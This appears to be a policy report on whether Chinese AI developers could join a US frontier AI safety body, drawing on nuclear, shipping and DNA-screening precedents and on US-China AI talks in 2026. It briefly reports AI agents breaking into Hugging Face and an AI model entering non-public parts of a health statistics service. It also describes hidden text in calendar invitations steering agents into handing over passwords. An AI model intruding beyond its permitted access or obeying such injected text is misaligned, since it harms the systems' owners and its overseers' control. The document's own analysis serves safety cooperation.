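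#### What happened to the Russian ships

The leading societies in Britain, Norway, France and the United States also stopped serving Russian companies. Many Russian tankers then moved to the Indian Register of Shipping, another IACS member. In February 2024 the US Treasury put sanctions on Sovcomflot, Russia's biggest shipping company, and its sanctioned tankers moved to the Russian register, according to Insurance Journal (2024). So pressure from Western governments left more Russian tankers with a certifier that no longer had to meet the association's standards.

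It is hard to say whether this made the ships more dangerous. The Paris MoU (2026), a group of mostly European port authorities, recorded no detentions in 146 inspections of ships certified by the Russian register. The Chinese society had four detentions in 1,360 inspections and earned the group's top rating for classification societies. But 146 inspections is a small sample, and sanctions keep many of the tankers that people worry about most away from European ports.

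When the Russian register was expelled, it lost its vote and a badge that insurers value, but not necessarily its access to the association's rules. That access stems from a competition case in which the European Commission suspected the association of unfairly keeping other societies out of its membership, working groups and technical documents. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2009) explains that the association settled the case in 2009 by promising clear membership criteria, places for outsiders in its working groups, and full access to its technical resolutions and their supporting documents. The promises were binding until October 2014, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2010), and the present charter still provides for outsiders to take part in technical work. A frontier AI body that kept its standards to itself could face a similar complaint in Europe.

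Shipping has a second check that AI lacks. If a classification society certifies a faulty ship, port inspectors can still find the fault and detain the ship, but nobody inspects an AI model when someone in Rotterdam downloads it from China. Ship rules also cover things like the thickness of steel, so sharing them reveals little to competitors and even less to spies.

### Comparing the cases on four points

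The groups differ in how secret their material is, who could misuse it, whether members suffer from accidents abroad, and what governments thought of them:

| Group | How secret is the material? | Could it help a competitor or attacker? | Does an accident abroad hurt members at home? | Did governments support the group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICH (medicine guidelines) | Mostly public | Very little | Yes, because medicines cross borders | Yes, regulators are members |
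| Rx-360 (supplier audits) | Reports only for those who pay | A supplier's competitors, possibly | Yes, through imported ingredients | The FTC cleared its audits |
| IGSC (DNA screening) | Procedure public, new flaws secret | Attackers, if they learn how to avoid screening | Yes, because diseases spread | Mostly, but the US restricted some BGI companies |
| WANO (nuclear operators) | Strictly confidential | Very little | Yes, through fallout and lost public trust | They let Russian and Chinese operators stay |
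| IACS (ship classification) | Rules public, meetings confidential | Very little | Sometimes, when unsafe ships visit | Yes, until sanctions on Russia |
| A frontier AI body | Standards public, warnings secret | Both, in the case of many warnings | Sometimes | The US accuses likely Chinese members of distillation |

WANO kept its Russian members while IACS expelled its Russian member, and the main difference was how governments treated the two industries. In 2022, governments quickly targeted Russian shipping but largely spared Rosatom, the state company that owns Rosenergoatom, partly because many reactors outside Russia depended on its fuel. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the outcome, because WANO shares the most confidential material and IACS publishes its rules. Both bodies are based in London and have to obey British sanctions. If Britain had sanctioned Rosenergoatom that March, WANO's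 lawyers might well have given the same advice as IACS's lawyers.

The biggest problem for AI is that shared safety information can be misused. WANO could promise that no nuclear plant would become isolated, because a Russian engineer who reads about a faulty valve in France can't do much harm with the information. But if a Chinese company received a method of hijacking AI systems that still worked, its government could use it the same day. The DNA screening group is the only other one in the table that regularly faces this problem, and it can publish most of what its members need.

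The third point is more favourable to admission, though AI companies suffer less from each other's accidents than nuclear operators do. If criminals attack American hospitals with a Chinese model, voters may demand strict rules for every developer. But if Alibaba's model gives bad medical advice in Shanghai, the harm stays in China, and OpenAI might even gain customers from the scandal. American companies therefore have good reason to help with the first kind of failure, but much less reason to help with the second.

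These five groups are also a biased sample, because rivals' failed attempts to set up a safety group would be much harder to find. Two of the five, WANO and Rx-360, began only after people had died. A frontier AI body would need American and Chinese companies to cooperate before an accident on that scale had persuaded them to.

American nuclear law restricts what American companies may tell foreign nuclear operators, but it contains a general authorisation for helping to prevent or correct a radiological emergency abroad. A company using it has to notify the Energy Department but doesn't have to file the usual application. The rules that cover AI have no comparable provision for urgent warnings. If the Commerce Department wrote one, an American developer could warn Zhipu about a dangerous flaw while there was still time to fix it.

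## What forms of membership could work, and for which companies?

Associate status would suit a private Chinese developer that isn't on the Entity List. The company could help write safety standards and read reports about problems that members had already fixed, but only full members would receive warnings about unfixed flaws. A company on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, could do little beyond the standards work. The most urgent warnings might have to go between governments. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December neither had publicly explained how it would work.

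### Full membership

As a full member, a Chinese developer would hear about a flaw as early as OpenAI does, and would have a good reason to report its own. Nuclear operators have shared information this way for decades, but little of it would help an attacker.

An AI safety body that gave a Chinese company full membership would probably fail quietly. Sharing in the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary, so American members who distrusted the newcomer wouldn't have to expel it. They could stop posting warnings to the forum and email each other instead. The Chinese company would then have a full vote in a body that did little, and any American member left off the emails would be worse off than before.

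### Associate status

The Forum could start by admitting associates fairly easily, because it already plans to pilot sharing with companies that aren't members. A Chinese associate could join the groups that draft tests and reporting formats, and receive incident reports once the affected developers had fixed the problem.

American companies have practical reasons to want Chinese developers in those groups. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council about the incident. Companies that may need a Chinese model in an emergency have an interest in how well its developer tests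 it.

Associates should be able to vote on the standards they are expected to follow. Lim (2026) points out in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal role in setting AI standards. A Chinese company would find it awkward to explain at home why it was following rules that only its American competitors could vote on.

It is also hard to keep a conversation within the limits of an associate's status. Suppose a drafting group is discussing whether a test for hijacked agents is too easy. To show that it is, an American engineer would naturally describe an attack that gets past it, which may be something the associate isn't supposed to hear. Separate meetings and mailing lists would help, as would a chair who knows when to stop a discussion.

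### A neutral secretariat

Members could instead send their reports to a small independent staff, perhaps in Singapore or Geneva, who would remove sensitive details before passing the reports on. NASA has run a similar system for American aviation since 1976. It collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, and removes anything that identifies the pilots before others can read the reports. Pilots trust NASA with this partly because it can't take away their licences.

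In AI, a full report might contain the hidden text that made an agent hand over passwords, the customer's name and the code that reproduced the attack. The cleaned version might say only that attackers have used hidden text in calendar invitations to manipulate at least one company's agents, and that developers should test for it. Engineers at Alibaba would then know to check their own agents for this weakness. The cleaned version probably contains too little technical information to need an export licence, though an American sender would want a lawyer to check.

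Cleaning removes what engineers most need, and the cleaned version would still show a skilled attacker where to look. The staff would know every member's secrets, so spies would try hard to hack or recruit them. Moving the office abroad wouldn't get around export law, so the sender should approve the cleaned version before it goes out, even though that takes time.

### Linked national bodies

American and Chinese companies could also keep separate bodies that sign an agreement to exchange draft standards, compare testing methods and eventually accept each other's test results. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which hosts the Chinese companies' safety commitments, would be a plausible partner for the Forum. Each body would choose its own members, so OpenAI wouldn't have to decide whether DeepSeek was safe to admit.

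This would give the two sides equal standing, which matters to Beijing. Shortly before the September talks, Chinese state television published a post that many people interpreted as China's conditions. The broadcaster wanted the talks to separate security threats from technological competition, and the United States to prove that any rules also applied to American companies, for example through outside audits. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, argued that the United States was already close to meeting the second demand. Illinois, for instance, will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

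American officials have suggested something similar, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. Their idea was to ask laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The think tank considered self-policing inadequate after the summer's incidents with runaway agents. It preferred a regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations from both countries. Linked industry bodies could help to organise this group.

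It also recommended that both countries publish their latest research on aligning and controlling AI, on the grounds that nobody gains a lasting advantage by keeping it secret. Even if only the Americans published, Chinese developers might build the methods into open models that people use worldwide. Publication would also remove the export problem. The argument is good for research on topics such as detecting deception, but weaker for training methods that also make a model more capable.

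Linked bodies would be slow, because every message would pass through two offices. Each body might also be too lenient when testing its own members' models. Linking the bodies wouldn't change what export and antitrust law allow.

### Reports carried by governments

In the last arrangement, a company tells its own government about a problem, and that government tells the rival government, which can warn its own companies. Everyone would know from the start that both governments see everything that is shared. Competitors would have less direct contact, and a government could authorise a warning that a company couldn't legally send by itself.

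#### What the two governments agreed in September

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first AI dialogue on 20 September, as part of the two countries' trade talks. 每经网's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported the commerce ministry's confirmation four days later. Bessent wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

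Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and would hold the next exchange by November. They had also agreed to establish a channel for incidents.

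#### Whether the November talks took place

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. A week earlier, Bessent had said the Shenzhen talks would cover testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention an alert channel. It reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and that Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence.

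The clearest result was the leaders' agreement, as Bessent described it afterwards, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The leaders' meeting may have been the promised exchange, as The Korea Times had expected in September. But on 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Either way, the November contacts did not publicly settle how companies' warnings would reach the other country. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

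#### What the channel leaves open

Public statements don't explain who will staff the channel, which incidents a government should report or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. The article also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

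OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June, one of its models entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that weren't open to the public. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well have suspected American spies. A quick call from American officials could have eased that suspicion, but only if OpenAI had noticed in time and the officials had known whom to call.

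Hotlines also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argued in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the two governments need to get used to talking before a crisis.

Companies have shown interest in an alert system. Roytburg reported that Amodei and Altman both asked the Security Council in September for incident reporting shared between countries. A government channel could work for rare emergencies. It would work poorly for jailbreaks that turn up every week, because officials in both capitals would have to approve each warning, and their intelligence agencies might prefer to keep some of the flaws for their own use. The channel also wouldn't do much to prevent incidents. Abiri therefore suggested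 that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### Three applicants and five items

The choice between these arrangements depends on who is applying and what members want to send. Suppose three Chinese developers apply to an American body. One is private and unlisted, one is on the Entity List, and one is unlisted but controlled by the state. None of them is under Treasury sanctions. The American members consider sending them five items:

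- a draft test standard that the body intends to publish
- a confidential report explaining the technical cause of an incident that the developer has fixed
- a jailbreak that still works
- a set of questions for testing whether a model can help make biological weapons
- one member's plan to delay a release

Each entry in the table gives the main obstacle. "State access" means that the applicant's government could obtain the item and misuse it.

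| Item | Private, unlisted | On the Entity List | State-controlled, unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft test standard | None | None | None |
| Incident report after the fix | None | Export law | None |
| Unpatched jailbreak | State access | Export law and state access | State access |
| Biological-risk test set | State access, and possibly export law | Export law and state access | State access, and possibly export law |
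| Planned release delay | Antitrust | Antitrust | Antitrust |

Export law and antitrust law are obstacles, though what they forbid depends on the details. Members decide for themselves whether to accept the risk that a state will gain access to what they share. An American body that refused to send DeepSeek a working jailbreak would usually be making its own choice, and it should say so rather than blame the law.

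Export law might restrict the biological test set even for unlisted companies, because American rules control technology for producing some dangerous pathogens, so a safety body would need to check each question in the set. American members can't safely discuss the release delay even with each other, so it is a problem for all members.

The answers are the same for private and state-controlled companies because a cautious sender assumes that Beijing can see any information either receives. But exchanges with a state-controlled company could lose the antitrust protection in America's cybersecurity law, so even a harmless incident report would carry slightly more legal risk. Linked national bodies would probably suit a state-controlled company better than individual membership, because officials would be openly involved.

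The table covers only what American members send. A Chinese company would have to check Chinese law before reporting a flaw of its own. The answers could also change suddenly if the Treasury sanctioned one of the three.

### How one risky member changes a group

A body keeps a secret only if all its members do. Suppose it has six members, each with a 2% chance of leaking a secret in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks it that year is 0.98^6, or about 89%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 11%.

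Now add a seventh member with a 20% chance of leaking. The chance of a year without leaks falls to 89% times 80%, or about 71%, and the chance of at least one leak rises to about 29%. The same method gives the chance over five years:

| Group | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Six members at 2% | 11% | 45% |
| Six at 2% and a seventh at 2% | 13% | 51% |
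| Six at 2% and a seventh at 20% | 29% | 82% |

Adding a seventh member does little harm if the newcomer is as careful as the other six, but a risky one contributes more risk than those six combined. The percentages behind this comparison are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and nobody has measured the real ones for any AI company.

The model also treats all leaks as equal, although a leaked jailbreak could affect thousands of companies and a leaked draft standard hardly matters. Associate status would help even if the seventh member stayed just as careless, because that member would have less to leak.

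It is also doubtful that members would leak independently. Hackers who broke into the body's mailing list would get everyone's secrets at once, and two Chinese members might face the same demand from the same ministry. If the two leaked independently, adding a second Chinese member with a 20% yearly chance of leaking would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 29% to 43%. If they always leaked together, it would stay at 29%. The first Chinese member could therefore be the hardest to accept, and later ones might add much less risk.

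The model also leaves out the benefits of admitting the newcomer. The seventh member adds an average of one leak every five years, so admitting it would be worth the risk if its warnings prevented more harm over five years than a typical leak causes. That comparison has to include the loss of warnings that other members stop sending because they don't trust the newcomer.

If members assume that a company's government sees everything the company receives, they should treat the chance of a leak as 100% instead of estimating it.

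### How could a body check its members?

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could confirm that each was keeping its safety commitments. It was published by the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together. Its twelve authors include researchers from both countries, so Beijing is more likely to consider it than a purely Western proposal.

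Shih and colleagues start by turning broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. "We test our models responsibly" is too vague. "An approved auditor ran this test on this model before we released it" is much better. They then discuss three approaches, which they think would work best in combination: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. A safety body might use them like this:

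- **Oversight.** Auditors could interview staff, read test records and rerun a sample of the tests. This needs little new technology, but the company could hide a model or a document from them.
- **Proof.** A developer could use cryptography to show that it had trained or tested a model in a certain way, without revealing the model itself. This could one day help to show that a company hadn't distilled a competitor's model, but it would be hard to do for a very large one.
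- **Infrastructure.** Equipment in a data centre could record how much computing power a company used, which might reveal a secret training run. The company would have to trust that the equipment wasn't also spying on it, and the inspectors would have to know about every data centre.

An auditor of an open model can publish a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested, and anyone who downloads the model can check that the fingerprint matches. Users of a closed model can't do this because they never see the weights. In this one respect, the Chinese developers that release their models openly would be easier to hold to a promise than OpenAI or Anthropic.

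Checking whether a member has passed on a warning is much harder than checking its promises about testing. The body could send each member a slightly different version, so that a published copy would show which member leaked it. This would catch a careless employee, but it would miss a leak to an intelligence agency that used the information quietly and never published it.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing, and involvement from governments and companies. A new body could sensibly begin with human auditors. The American companies that signed the White House accord already have to hire outside auditors by the end of December, so they could offer to undergo the same kind of check that they ask a Chinese associate to accept.

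### Rules for joining, suspension and leaving

A body should settle its admission rules before the first Chinese company applies. It could ask every applicant, including American ones, to disclose its main owners, any state-appointed directors and any legal duty to report flaws to a government. An independent panel should decide on applications, because existing members have a commercial interest in refusing a competitor. New members could spend their first year as associates, and the body could publish what they must do to gain fuller access.

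Suspensions need different rules for different causes:

| Cause | What the body does | What protects the member |
|---|---|---|
| A law forbids some sharing | Stops only that sharing, at once | A review every three months |
| Members suspect a leak | Stops sending the company warnings for 30 days | An independent investigation |
| An investigator confirms a serious breach | Expels the company by a three-quarters vote | Published reasons and an outside appeal |

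Regular reviews matter because temporary measures tend to last. Huawei's suspension from FIRST has lasted more than seven years. A suspended company should still hear about flaws in its own products, wherever the law allows, because its customers haven't done anything wrong.

To reduce the risk of a clash with China's anti-sanctions law, the body's rules should let a member withhold anything its own country's law forbids it to send, and should not name any country's blacklist.

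A company that gives notice that it is leaving should stop receiving new warnings the same day. Otherwise it could spend its last three months as a member collecting confidential information. It should delete the files it has and keep each flaw confidential until the affected developers have fixed it, though its engineers will remember some of what they read. A company that gets a new controlling owner should have to apply again. Any safety certificate that a company's model has earned should stay valid until it expires, because the company's departure doesn't make the model more dangerous.

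If a letter like the one that froze Anthropic's models stopped American members from working with a Chinese member, the Americans might be the ones who have to leave. The body should decide in advance who would then keep its archive of confidential reports. The simplest answer is to let each company take back what it sent and have the staff destroy the rest.
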